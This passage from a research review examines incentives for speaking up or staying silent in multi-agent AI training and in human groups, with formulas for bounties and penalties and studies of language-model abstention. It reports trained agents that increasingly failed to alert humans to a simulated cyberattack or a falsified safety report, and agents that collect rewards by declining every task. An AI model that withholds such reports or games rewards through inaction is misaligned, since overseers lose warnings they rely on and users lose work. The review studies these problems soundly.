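The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is only three problems, and ReMA's average over all seven benchmarks went up, so these scores don't show that laziness made the trained team worse than the untrained one. The comparison with a single agent is more telling. Adding a second agent and training it with ReMA gave a lower average than training one agent alone, while Dr. MAMR gave a higher one. (The paper's main results give Dr. MAMR 78.6 on MATH500 instead of 78.4.)

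Both changes to the credit seem to matter. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder problems, Dr. MAMR scored 52.3%. Restoring the division by turns lowered the score to 47.9%, and removing the reward for influence lowered it to 45.3%. Removing the option to restart had a smaller effect, lowering it to 50.6%.

Rewarding influence has a drawback similar to that of LAIES, because a confusing message can change another agent's next step as much as a helpful one can. Dr. MAMR limits this by also rewarding the team for correct answers. Answers are easy to check in maths, but on tasks where nobody can check the result reliably, rewarding influence might mostly lead agents to send more messages.

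### Nine agents with one shared reward

A shared reward doesn't always make agents lazy, even without any attempt to assign credit. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work as an organisation. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same model. Training gives everything the agents write the same advantage, based on the organisation's total reward.

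Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The trained model scored higher as an organisation with eight specialists than as a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. But a single agent allowed to write as much text as the whole organisation recovered about four-fifths of the gain, and the organisation's main advantage was speed.

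Benchmark scores don't show whether every specialist was useful. During training, the organisations planned less often for several agents to build different components, and more often for one agent to build while others tested and reviewed. The share of runs containing a review rose from 40% to 67%. This looks more like specialisation than laziness, but Zarov and colleagues didn't measure how much each agent contributed to the result.

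Their training also included several incentives to be active. An organisation that hired fewer specialists than its budget allowed received a penalty. A time limit made parallel work useful, because even a strong agent couldn't finish everything alone. The weaker footballer would have a similar reason to shoot if the better player could take only a few shots per match.

In several environments, Zarov and colleagues also left attempts with zero reward out of training, to avoid encouraging inaction. In some tasks, such as those with financial losses, an attempt can score below zero, while doing nothing scores exactly zero. If four attempts score 4, −10, −6 and 0, and the last one did nothing, the average is −3, so doing nothing has an advantage of 3 and training would encourage it. But excluding zero-reward attempts also means the model gets no encouragement for doing nothing when every available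 option would lose money.

### Caution in games the model hadn't trained on

Zarov and colleagues also tested versions of the model from different stages of training on games it had not been trained on. In a *public goods game*, each agent decides how much of its money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. Average contributions rose from 49% at step 50 to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150, and recovered to just over 50% by the end. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. This game tests free-riding more than fear of failure, because a contribution helps the group whatever the others do.

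The *stag hunt* is closer to the problem of risky proposals. Eight agents each chose between a hare, which guaranteed 4 tokens, and a stag, which gave more but only if at least six of them chose it. During training, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and successful hunts fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three.

The agents' written reasoning also became more cautious. The share of agents who mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% at step 50 to between 96% and 100% from step 150 onwards, while openly self-interested language didn't increase. After a hunt failed because only four agents had joined, one agent called choosing the stag again "a risky bet". By the end of training, about half of the hunts failed, so agents had good reason to doubt one another. As with the prey hunters, each agent's caution gave the others more reason to be cautious.

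This is evidence of risk avoidance in a model trained on collective rewards, but it doesn't show that collective rewards caused it, because Zarov and colleagues didn't train a comparable model on individual rewards. For some long tasks, they also used an objective designed to make the agents more averse to risk. By its formula, training would discourage a bet with equal chances of doubling the agents' wealth and cutting it by 60%, although that bet increases wealth by 20% on average. Training with this objective could have made the model more cautious in other settings too.

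The written reasoning is weaker evidence than the choices. Most agents already mentioned the guaranteed payoff at the stage when nearly all of them chose the stag. Their reasoning also grew from about 700 to 1,100 words, which gave them more room to mention any one consideration.

In another game, eight agents were in an underwater habitat without enough air, and two had to leave for the other six to survive. Enough agents left in time in all 270 runs of the versions up to step 190. At step 200, everyone still aboard ran out of air in two of 30 runs. The agents had drawn lots, but most of those chosen refused to go, and nobody took their place. One of them offered to leave "if the group thinks I should", then stayed. This resembles a volunteer's dilemma, though a volunteer here loses far more than an agent whose proposal fails. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, because two failures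 scattered at random over the ten versions tested would both fall in the same version about 10% of the time.

The change was clearer in how often agents reported problems to humans. In a simulated test where other agents were planning a cyberattack, none of the model's agents joined in, but the share of runs in which an agent alerted the people running the test fell from 77% at step 50 to at most 3% from step 150 onwards. Agents still considered raising the alarm in nearly every run until step 180, so a failure to notice the problem doesn't explain most of this silence.

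Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. If so, agents can stop speaking up without being punished for it. The pattern wasn't universal. In a scenario about a falsified safety report, the share of agents who told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, then recovered to 68% at step 190 and ended at 53%.

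## Social loafing and fear of blame in human groups

People in groups can fall silent for different reasons that need opposite remedies. Some put in little effort because their colleagues seem to be doing the job already. Others have useful ideas but expect to be blamed if those ideas fail. A manager can get the first group to do more by recording who contributed what, but the same record shows whose idea failed, which may make the second group even quieter.

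### Rope pulling and shouting

*Social loafing* is the tendency of people to put in less effort in a group than alone. Research on it began with Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who had men pull on a rope alone and in groups, and published his results in 1913. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that one man pulled with an average force of 63 kg. Three men managed 160 kg instead of the 189 kg they would have produced at that rate, and eight managed 248 kg instead of 504 kg.

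The men may have pulled at different moments or in different directions. The psychologist Ivan Steiner noticed that the loss grew in proportion to the number of pairs in the group, each of which is a chance for poor coordination. A group of three has three pairs and a group of eight has 28, and both lost between 9 and 10 kg per pair. Poor coordination could therefore explain Ringelmann's whole result, even if every man pulled as hard as he could.

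Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) repeated the experiment with 17 groups of six students and found a similar decline. They then tested effort separately with *pseudo-groups*, in which a blindfolded participant pulled alongside assistants who only pretended to pull. Participants pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they believed they had one partner and at 85% when they believed they had two or more. Poor coordination can't explain this, because only one person was pulling. Real pairs had pulled at 91% and real groups of six at 78%, so lower effort seems to account for the whole loss in pairs and about two-thirds of it in groups of six.

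The design still had a flaw, because participants who weren't pulling stood and watched. Someone who pulled alone had the largest audience and may have tried harder for that reason. Latané and colleagues kept the audience the same size. They had 36 male students shout as loudly as possible while wearing blindfolds and headphones. The headphones played a recording of six people shouting, so nobody could tell whether anyone else was shouting. On some trials, one student believed that others were shouting with him, while the others knew he was shouting alone. The table gives each person's output as a percentage of what he produced when he knew he was shouting alone.

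| | Two people | Six people |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person in real groups | 66% | 36% |
| Output per person in pseudo-groups | 82% | 74% |
| Loss from lower effort | 18 points | 26 points |
| Loss from poor coordination | 16 points | 38 points |

Latané and colleagues conclude that each cause accounts for about half of the loss. The coordination loss here includes sound waves cancelling each other out, which has no equivalent in most jobs.

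Latané and colleagues suggest that, because the same students shouted alone and in groups, they may have saved their voices for the solo trials, when the score was clearly theirs. If so, the experiment probably exaggerates how much people would reduce their effort in a job where they always worked as a group.

### Why people ease off

Latané and colleagues offer three explanations. People may think the others are slacking and do the same, or they may aim for enough noise instead of as much as possible. They may also see less connection between their own effort and any reward. If a group of n people shares its rewards equally, each member gets back only 1/n of what their own effort adds. In a group of six that is a sixth, yet the students' effort fell by only about a quarter, much less than this incentive alone would suggest.

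Karau and Williams (1993), in *Social Loafing*, built a more general theory, the *collective effort model*. In this model, people work hard if they expect their effort to improve their own performance, their performance to improve the group's result, and the group's result to bring them something they value. The model multiplies the strengths of these three links, so one weak link is enough to remove the motivation.

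Suppose an engineer who spends an hour reading server logs has an 80% chance of finding the fault. If the engineer works alone, that hour raises the chance of a repair by 80 percentage points. If a colleague is 90% likely to find the fault anyway, the same hour adds only 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. The engineer is equally capable in both cases, but in the second case the engineer's work has little effect on the group's result.

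Karau and Williams combined the results of 78 studies and found that people who worked collectively put in, on average, 0.44 standard deviations less effort than people who worked alone. This is a moderate effect. If effort follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person working alone would try harder than a randomly chosen group member about 62% of the time.

People loafed less when somebody could evaluate their individual contribution, when the task meant something to them and when their contribution was unique. They also loafed less among people they knew, and did not loaf noticeably in groups they valued highly. They loafed more when they expected their colleagues to do well. Loafing was weaker among women and in East Asian samples. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, where strangers worked briefly on tasks they had little reason to care about. The meta-analysis suggests that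 loafing is strongest under those conditions.

### When people work harder in a group

People sometimes work harder in a group than alone to make up for colleagues they expect to do badly, an effect called *social compensation*. Williams and Karau demonstrated it in 1991 by asking students to think of uses for everyday objects, with their ideas counted either individually or towards a shared total. Students who generally distrusted others produced more ideas when the total was shared, while more trusting students produced fewer.

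Trust might go along with other personality differences, so a second experiment manipulated expectations directly. An assistant posing as a participant told some students that he would work hard and others that he wouldn't. Students compensated for the partner who planned to do little. In a third experiment, students also compensated for a partner who said he was bad at such tasks, but only when the task seemed important.

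The engineer's case fits part of this pattern. With a colleague who is only 20% likely to find the fault, an hour with the logs adds 64 points instead of 8, so the engineer has much more reason to read them. But 64 is still less than the 80 points the engineer would add alone. People work harder in a group than alone only if the group's result matters more to them than their own result would. Compensation also requires a job that one person can rescue. In the labour game that Schiavone and colleagues analysed, neither agent was willing to finish the job alone, and doubts about a partner made both less willing to start.

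Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues argue that social psychologists came to see loafing as nearly inevitable partly because they relied on laboratory experiments. Their own field studies and studies based on written scenarios show that individuals often work harder in groups. In *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues reanalysed one of the largest data sets, 302,576 swimming performances from individual and relay races, and found evidence of extra effort in relays.

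Relay times aren't directly comparable with individual times, because every relay swimmer after the first can start moving before the previous swimmer touches the wall. When Skorski, Etxebarria and Thompson (2016) adjusted the times of 166 elite men for this flying start, the difference between relay and individual times disappeared. Relays may still prevent loafing, since everyone can see each swimmer's time and nobody else can swim that leg, but this finding weakens the evidence that people try harder in a team than they would alone.

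Researchers mostly studied gains and losses in effort separately until *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021) combined them in a preregistered meta-analysis. It was the first to do so, according to a press release from the researchers' university, TU Dortmund (2021). Their model extends Karau and Williams's to cover both gains and losses, which fits the evidence better than a general rule that groups make people lazy.

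Visible competition can also raise effort. In an 1898 experiment, Norman Triplett found that children turned a fishing reel faster against a competitor than alone. *A replication of Triplett's 'social facilitation experiment'* (2025) confirmed the effect, with some variation by age and gender, using a protocol the journal accepted in advance. However, turning a reel is a simple task that doesn't require children to propose anything that could turn out to be wrong.

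### Fear of being judged

Psychologists call worry about other people's judgement *evaluation apprehension*. Collaros and Anderson (1969) told members of brainstorming groups how many of the others were experienced at the task. Groups produced the fewest ideas when every member believed that all the others were experts. The collective effort model also predicts this result, because capable colleagues make a person's own contribution less necessary. But members of these groups also reported feeling more inhibited, which suggests that fear was at least part of the reason.

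People who brainstorm together usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately. In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Diehl and Stroebe (1987) compared several explanations for this across four experiments. In the first, participants produced more ideas when they expected to be assessed individually rather than as a group, which fits social loafing. In the second, participants working alone produced fewer ideas when they were made to worry about evaluation.

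The main cause of the gap between groups and individuals was a third effect, *production blocking*. Only one person can speak at a time, so the others forget or drop their ideas while they wait. A quiet member of a meeting may therefore be neither lazy nor frightened, and letting people write their ideas down could help more than changing any reward or penalty.

These experiments probably understate the fear of blame at work, because an employee who suggests something foolish may have to work with the same manager for years, while a student in a laboratory is only briefly embarrassed.

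### Silence at work

*Employee silence* means withholding information or suggestions that could help the organisation. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, 34 of whom remembered at least one time they had felt unable to raise a concern with their superiors. Asked why people stay silent, 12 mentioned the fear that others would label them or think badly of them, 11 mentioned damage to a relationship, and nine mentioned retaliation or punishment. Ten mentioned the belief that speaking up would change nothing.

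Fear and futility need different remedies. Suppose preparing a proposal for a server repair takes effort worth 1 point. As before, the repair has a 60% chance of working, success brings the proposer 10 points, and failure brings a penalty of L. With L = 15 and a manager who tries every repair, the proposer expects 6 − 6 − 1 = −1 point and stays silent. Abolishing the penalty raises this to 5 points. But if the manager tries only one proposal in ten, the proposer expects 0.1 × 6 − 1 = −0.4 points even without a penalty, and will speak up only if the manager starts trying more proposals.

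Studies disagree about whether fear or futility more often keeps people silent. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees mentioned futility less often than fear of a bad reputation, but slightly more often than fear of retaliation. They could give several reasons, so adding up the three kinds of fear could count some people more than once. In contrast, *Debunking Four Myths About Employee Silence* (Detert, Burris and Harrison, 2010) reported that Americans in a national survey more often withheld suggestions because speaking up seemed pointless than because they feared the consequences. The results may differ partly because people had different issues in mind, since reporting a superior's misconduct is more dangerous than suggesting a better form.

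Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, offer another way to reconcile these findings. Someone can make many suggestions and still hide the most important problem, so speaking up and staying silent are not simply opposites. In their meta-analysis and further surveys, the belief that one could make a difference was more closely related to how much people spoke up than to how much they withheld. The reverse was true of psychological safety, the belief that one can take a risk in front of colleagues without suffering for it. By this account, a company that removes penalties but ignores suggestions might hear about more of its problems without getting many new ideas.

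Fear of speaking up and the belief that it is futile often occur together. *An Approach–Inhibition Model of Employee Silence* (Morrison, See and Pan, 2015) reports three studies in which people who felt less powerful were more likely to stay silent. How strong this link was depended on how open they thought the listener was. Powerless employees are easier to punish and easier to ignore, so the link doesn't show whether fear or futility keeps them quiet.

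Employees also have some reason to be cautious even when their ideas are good. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) distinguished suggestions that challenge how an organisation works from suggestions that support or refine it. Across a field study and two experiments, managers saw employees who raised challenges as worse performers, less loyal and more threatening than those who made supportive suggestions, and were less likely to endorse their ideas. In the repair case, the equivalent is a penalty for proposing at all. A lone agent facing L = 9 expects 2.4 points from proposing a repair, but −0.6 if every proposal loses 3 points regardless of how well the repair works.

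People can expect a penalty for speaking up even if they have never experienced one. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) describes unspoken rules that employees follow, such as never embarrassing the boss in public or never speaking up without solid data. Employees can bring these beliefs from earlier jobs, school or family life, so a team may stay silent even under a new manager who has never punished anyone.

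Most research on workplace silence relies on surveys that ask employees about both their own silence and its supposed causes. An employee in a bad mood may answer every question gloomily, and someone who rarely speaks up may decide afterwards that speaking up would have been useless. Burris's experiments are stronger evidence of cause and effect, because he controlled what the employee said. However, they show how managers respond to a challenge, not how many good ideas employees withhold because of those responses. *The impact of social loafing on college students' classroom silence* cites research that links fair treatment at work with less withholding of knowledge, which is consistent with both fear and trust playing a role.

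### Why failing to act attracts less blame

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Spranca, Minsk and Baron tested it in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991), using stories in which a person either acts or fails to act, with the same motive and the same result. In one, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match and knows that a restaurant's salad dressing contains something the opponent is allergic to. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing when the opponent orders it. Many participants thought recommending it was worse, although others saw no difference.

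Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) replicated the effect. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) then combined 21 samples in a preregistered meta-analysis and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger when people judged morality or blame than when they made decisions themselves. Some tests suggested that journals had published too few negative results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

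This is separate from the problem that withheld repairs leave no record. The participants in these studies knew exactly what the silent tennis player had failed to do, and many still blamed him less. So even a company that discovered every withheld repair might still treat a failed repair as worse than an equally damaging outage.

People also take advantage of this leniency. In *The Omission Strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) ran a game in which one person could take money from another, either by acting or by doing nothing. When a third person could punish the taker, takers more often chose to do nothing. The researchers therefore interpret omission as a strategy for avoiding punishment, not merely as an error of judgement. Taking money differs from withholding a useful idea, but the result supports the main worry about failure penalties, because the possibility of punishment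 moved people towards inaction without making the outcome any better for the victim.

The meta-analysis also found some indication that the bias depends on whether the person had a responsibility to act, but Yeung and colleagues had too few studies to settle the point. If the bias does depend on this, assigning someone to watch the server would make them easier to blame for staying silent, and so reduce the advantage of doing nothing.

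### When contributions carry a name

Recording each person's contribution is one of the best-supported remedies for social loafing. In *Identifiability as a Deterrent to Social Loafing*, Williams, Harkins and Latané (1981) led some students to believe that individual microphones could pick out each voice as they shouted. They shouted as hard in groups as alone. Students who believed that nobody could ever identify their output made less noise in both situations.

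People loaf less when others can judge their work, which requires more than knowing who did it. Harkins and Jackson (1985), in *The Role of Evaluation in Eliminating Social Loafing*, asked people to list uses for an object. The researchers either kept each person's list separate or pooled the lists, and told participants either that everyone had the same object or that each had a different one. People produced more ideas only when their lists were separate and they were told everyone had the same object, because only then could somebody judge whether they had done well. A log of who proposed which repair may therefore do little to reduce loafing unless somebody compares the entries, and a frightened employee would want to avoid that comparison.

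The most direct evidence of a conflict comes from Bartis, Szymanski and Harkins (1988), in *Evaluation and Performance*. They asked some students to think of as many uses for a knife as possible and others to think of creative uses. Half of each group expected the researchers to evaluate them individually. Students aiming for quantity listed more uses when they expected evaluation, but those aiming for creativity had less creative ideas. If this extends to work, a company that evaluates individuals would get more routine repairs and fewer unusual ones.

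Anonymity can help people contribute even when criticism is harsh. Connolly, Jessup and Valacich (1990), in *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups*, studied groups that exchanged ideas by computer, either anonymously or under their names. In each group, an assistant posing as a member sent either supportive or critical comments. The anonymous groups with a critical member produced the largest number of original solutions. The named groups with a supportive member were the most satisfied but produced the fewest original solutions. The average quality of the ideas did not differ.

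So criticism was not harmful in itself, at least when it could not be linked to a particular person. Loafing theory predicts that anonymous members will contribute less, but these members didn't. They may have had little opportunity to loaf, because the task was short and they had little else to do. On a busy team, an anonymous suggestion box might stay empty.

People can also evaluate their own effort without giving anyone else the power to blame them. Szymanski and Harkins (1987), in *Social Loafing and Self-Evaluation With a Social Standard*, found that people stopped loafing when they could compare their own output with the average, even if the researchers could not see who had produced what. Harkins and Szymanski (1989), in *Social Loafing and Group Evaluation*, found a similar effect when members could compare the whole group's output with a standard. A company could tell each engineer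 privately how many repairs colleagues usually propose, without publishing a list of failures.

A manager could evaluate how people reached a proposal instead of whether it worked. *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) found that people made better judgements when they had to explain their procedure than when they answered only for the outcome. An engineer who read the logs carefully and proposed a repair with a 60% chance of working would then not be penalised if it failed. However, the manager has to be able to recognise careful work, and engineers may spend time on documentation that protects them without improving the repair.

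None of these experiments fined people for failed proposals. They show that evaluation affects effort and creativity in different ways, but not how large a penalty would need to be before the loss of good proposals outweighed the reduction in loafing. To find that out, an experiment would need to vary the penalty and the visibility of contributions separately, and let participants stay silent.

### Checking a colleague's work

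It also matters who can see a contribution. People may loaf less when a manager can see their work, but a colleague who sees it may decide that little is left to do. This is a problem in hospitals and airports, where a second person often repeats a safety check. If two inspectors work independently and each finds 70% of faults, together they find 91%. If the second inspector relaxes and finds only 40% of the faults the first missed, the total drops to 82%.

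Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this with simulated mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people searched for rare targets alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked. Neither inspector loafed, and people in pairs searched for longer than people working alone. They found more targets but also raised more false alarms.

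In the second experiment, the second inspector could see the first inspector's marks and spent significantly less time on the images. The two inspectors found similar numbers of targets, and the second raised fewer false alarms, so some of the reduction in effort may have been sensible. Pairs still found more targets than individuals did. Each condition had so few people that the experiments could reliably detect only large differences between groups, so the absence of loafing in the first experiment is a tentative finding.

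Earlier studies that Cymek reviews had similar results. In a simulated chemical plant, people who could see a reliable partner's quality ratings checked much less themselves and missed more defects, while the partner who went first didn't loaf. In another study, the second person to check a document spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague, but not after a less reliable one. The collective effort model predicts this, because a good first check leaves the second person less to contribute.

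A company that wants independent opinions on a proposed repair could therefore let a manager see each reviewer's comments immediately, but hide them from the other reviewers until everyone has responded. This would probably mean more duplicated work and, judging by Cymek's results, more objections to repairs that have nothing wrong with them.

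## Paying for success and charging for silence

A company whose agents hold back good repairs can lower the failure penalty, but it will then get more bad repairs too. It can instead keep the penalty and change the other payoffs. A *success bounty* r goes only to an agent whose proposal succeeds. An *omission penalty* s applies to an agent that stays silent when the company expected it to act.

### The confidence at which an agent proposes

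Suppose an agent believes that its repair will work with probability p and that nobody else will succeed with probability x. As before, every agent gains B if at least one repair works, and a proposer whose repair fails loses L.

If the agent stays silent, it pays s and gains B only if somebody else succeeds, so it expects (1 − x)B − s. If it proposes, it gains B + r when its repair works. When its repair fails, it loses L but may still gain B from a colleague's repair. It therefore expects

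p(B + r) + (1 − p)[(1 − x)B − L].

Proposing is the better choice when this is more than the agent expects from silence, which simplifies to

p > (L − s) / (L + r + Bx).

The right-hand side is the confidence above which an agent proposes. The table gives it for L = 9 and B = 10.

| | No colleagues (x = 1) | One colleague proposes a 60% repair (x = 0.4) | Others are certain to succeed (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
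| No bounty, no omission penalty | 47% | 69% | never proposes |
| Bounty of 6 | 36% | 47% | 60% |
| Omission penalty of 3 | 32% | 46% | 67% |
| Both | 24% | 32% | 40% |
| Omission penalty of 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without a bounty, an agent that is sure others will succeed has nothing to gain from its own repair, so it never proposes. With a bounty of 6, it proposes whenever it is more than 60% confident in its repair.

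These figures assume that the agent weighs gains and losses equally. If it counts each lost point as two, a penalty of 9 counts as 18. With a bounty of 6 and others certain to succeed, it then proposes only when it is more than 75% confident. The company would have to double the bounty to bring that threshold back to 60%.

They also assume that the agent judges its own chances correctly. Suppose an agent believes its repairs work 80% of the time when they really work 50% of the time. With the same bounty, it proposes and loses 1.5 points on average. To keep it quiet, the company would need a penalty of at least 24, which would also silence a colleague who is rightly 75% sure.

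### How large the bounty should be

A bounty can also produce too many proposals. When five agents each had a repair with a 60% chance of working and the penalties were real losses, the best plan was three proposals. With a bounty of 6, all five agents propose, because the confidence required to propose never rises above 60%.

A bounty of 5 produces the right number of proposals if the agents know how many others are proposing. With two others proposing, the chance that both fail is 16%, so a third agent needs to be only 58% confident, and it proposes. With three others proposing, a fourth would need to be 61% confident, so it stays silent. But this works only for bounties between about 4.4 and 5.4, and a designer who doesn't know the agents' chances of success could easily miss that range.

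A better rule is to pay for what a success adds. If nobody else succeeds, a working repair gives the other four agents 40 points between them. The company could pay 40 points to a proposer whose repair is the only one that works, and nothing when two or more work. A successful proposer then expects a bounty of 40x, which is 6.4 points for the third proposer and 2.6 for the fourth. The third needs to be 53% confident and the fourth 74%, so three propose, and the company never has to estimate x. This is a difference reward paid as a bounty. However, each proposer now does better if its colleagues fail, so it has a reason to keep useful information from them.

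### Charging for silence

An omission penalty takes fewer points than a bounty to change an agent's behaviour. To make an agent propose at 10% confidence when it is sure that others will succeed, the company would have to offer a bounty of 81 points or deduct 8.1 points for silence.

This also makes it easier to set omission penalties too high. Once s reaches L, an agent loses as much by staying silent as by failing, so it might as well file a hopeless proposal. If the company demands a weekly proposal from each of its five agents and deducts 9 points for missing one, it will get five proposals a week whether or not the agents have read the logs, and somebody will have to review the filler. A smaller penalty avoids this but still penalises agents that looked carefully and correctly found nothing worth trying.

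The company could instead charge for silence only when the server stays down. A silent agent then pays s with probability x, and the required confidence becomes

(L − sx) / (L + r + Bx).

With a charge of 9, no bounty and one colleague proposing a repair that is 60% likely to work, the agent proposes only when it is more than 42% confident, instead of filing every idea it has. But x is 1 for an agent with no colleagues, so it would still file hopeless proposals. Even this kind of charge should therefore be smaller than the failure penalty.

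### Exams that allow "I don't know"

Examiners face a similar problem when they want candidates to answer only if they are reasonably sure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, where t is the confidence a model should need before answering. The formula for proposers gives the same threshold, t, when r = 1, L = t/(1 − t) and there is no team benefit or omission penalty. To make a model answer only when it is more than 75% sure, a wrong answer has to lose 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3), and for a threshold of 90% it has to lose 9.

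Most of the popular benchmarks in the paper's survey deduct nothing for a wrong answer, so they reward guessing. Some human exams, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams, do deduct points for mistakes, and candidates know the rule in advance. The paper recommends telling language models the scoring rule too.

The published successor to that paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows that an examiner can get the same effect by giving t points for abstaining and nothing for a mistake. A company could likewise pay agents for staying silent instead of fining them for failure. But as Zhao found with SYLVA, an agent can then collect the payment by declining every task.

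### Whether language models respond to stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, with the scoring rule written into each prompt. All four abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. Stating the rule also improved their scores. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question without the rule in its prompt and 0.18 with it, and Grok 4's average rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models were still too confident, and when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored worse than if they had abstained on every question.

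Other tests found almost no adjustment. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models penalties from 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. The models kept answering almost everything, even on very hard questions and even when the researchers told them to use their own confidence to decide.

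Wang and colleagues then applied the rule on the models' behalf, removing any answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. Over penalties of 10 and above, this raised GPT-5-mini's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten models in this comparison still scored below zero, the score for never answering. Their stated confidence was useful but too high, so the right threshold still let through too many wrong answers.

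*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports similar results with 11 models and penalties of up to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong.

Prompt wording may explain some of the disagreement between these tests. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated level. With the first prompt, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. The paper then tested 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and with 13 of them the model abstained more than 80% of the time when the required confidence was 100%.

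In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the stakes. Across 12 versions of small open models, the average abstention rate was 20% when the prompt stated a required confidence of 75%. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised it to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase also made the models abstain slightly less. The models were responding to the offer of a particular reply, not to the stakes.

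A model might ignore the stakes because it can't tell how likely it is to be right. To check this, Moon showed the models their own answers with a stated probability that each was correct. They still barely responded to the required confidence. The larger Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did respond in this test, but changing the required confidence made little difference when they had to judge their own answers.

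By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the payoffs almost exactly when deciding whether to pay for a lookup in Malenfant's game. It was told what the lookup would earn, so it didn't have to estimate its own chance of success. Sol is also newer than the models in the abstention tests, and much larger than Moon's. It may be better at both tasks, but these results don't show whether it is.

A company that writes "failed repairs lose 9 points" into its agents' instructions therefore can't assume that they will propose at the confidence the formula gives, or that a quiet agent is responding to the penalty. To find out, it would have to change only the penalty in the prompt and see whether the agents' proposals change.

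### Building the penalty into training

Training has a much stronger effect than a warning in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small model on logic puzzles about characters who either always tell the truth or always lie. Each copy received 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer, which varied between copies.

| Penalty in training | Behaviour after training |
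|---|---|
| 0 | Almost never abstained, and got about 15% of answers wrong |
| 1, 2 or 5 | Under 2% wrong, abstaining on about 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | Under 1% wrong, still answering most easy puzzles |
| 20 | Abstained on everything |

The copy trained with a penalty of 20 could have done much better. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the copy trained at 10 as if wrong answers lost 20 points, it averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while a model that always abstains gets 0. The silent copy had therefore learned to abstain when it could have scored higher by answering selectively, even at the higher penalty.

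The copy trained with a penalty of 10 nearly did the same. After about 80 steps it was abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles, but by step 300 that had fallen to 10%. The penalty probably came too early, when the model was still making many mistakes. As with the robot that avoided falling, raising the penalty gradually might help, though Mohamadi and colleagues didn't report testing that at a penalty of 20.

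The trade-off was less clear-cut on competition maths problems. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.8%, but the model then abstained on about a third of the problems. A single model trained with the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it and did worse than the separate copies.

Moon also tried to train one model to follow different stated requirements. After training on examples with required confidences of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at 50%. At 30%, which it hadn't seen in training, it should have answered more, but it answered only 17%. It was also sensitive to wording. At a required confidence of 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. Training with four levels instead of two fixed the first problem but not the sensitivity to wording.

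A designer can estimate the model's chance of being right and have a separate program, rather than the model, decide whether to submit the answer. Moon made this estimate by asking the model whether its answer was true and adjusting the result using questions with known answers. At a required confidence of 50%, the program submitted 46% of answers and scored much higher than the models did when they decided for themselves. But when Moon applied an adjustment based on one set of trivia questions to another set, the program submitted too many answers and, at a required confidence of 75%, scored worse than never answering. A company using this method would need a record of past repairs to problems like its current ones.

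### Charging for every intervention

When nobody can tell whether an action failed, or when the action uses up resources even if it works, the designer can penalise acting, whatever the result. *Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) studies this for a single learning agent. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task, with situations, actions and rewards. The paper adds a "lazy" action, which leaves the decision to a fixed default policy, and every other action incurs a penalty η.

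The agent should take control in situation s only when the gap

G(s) = max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) under the default policy

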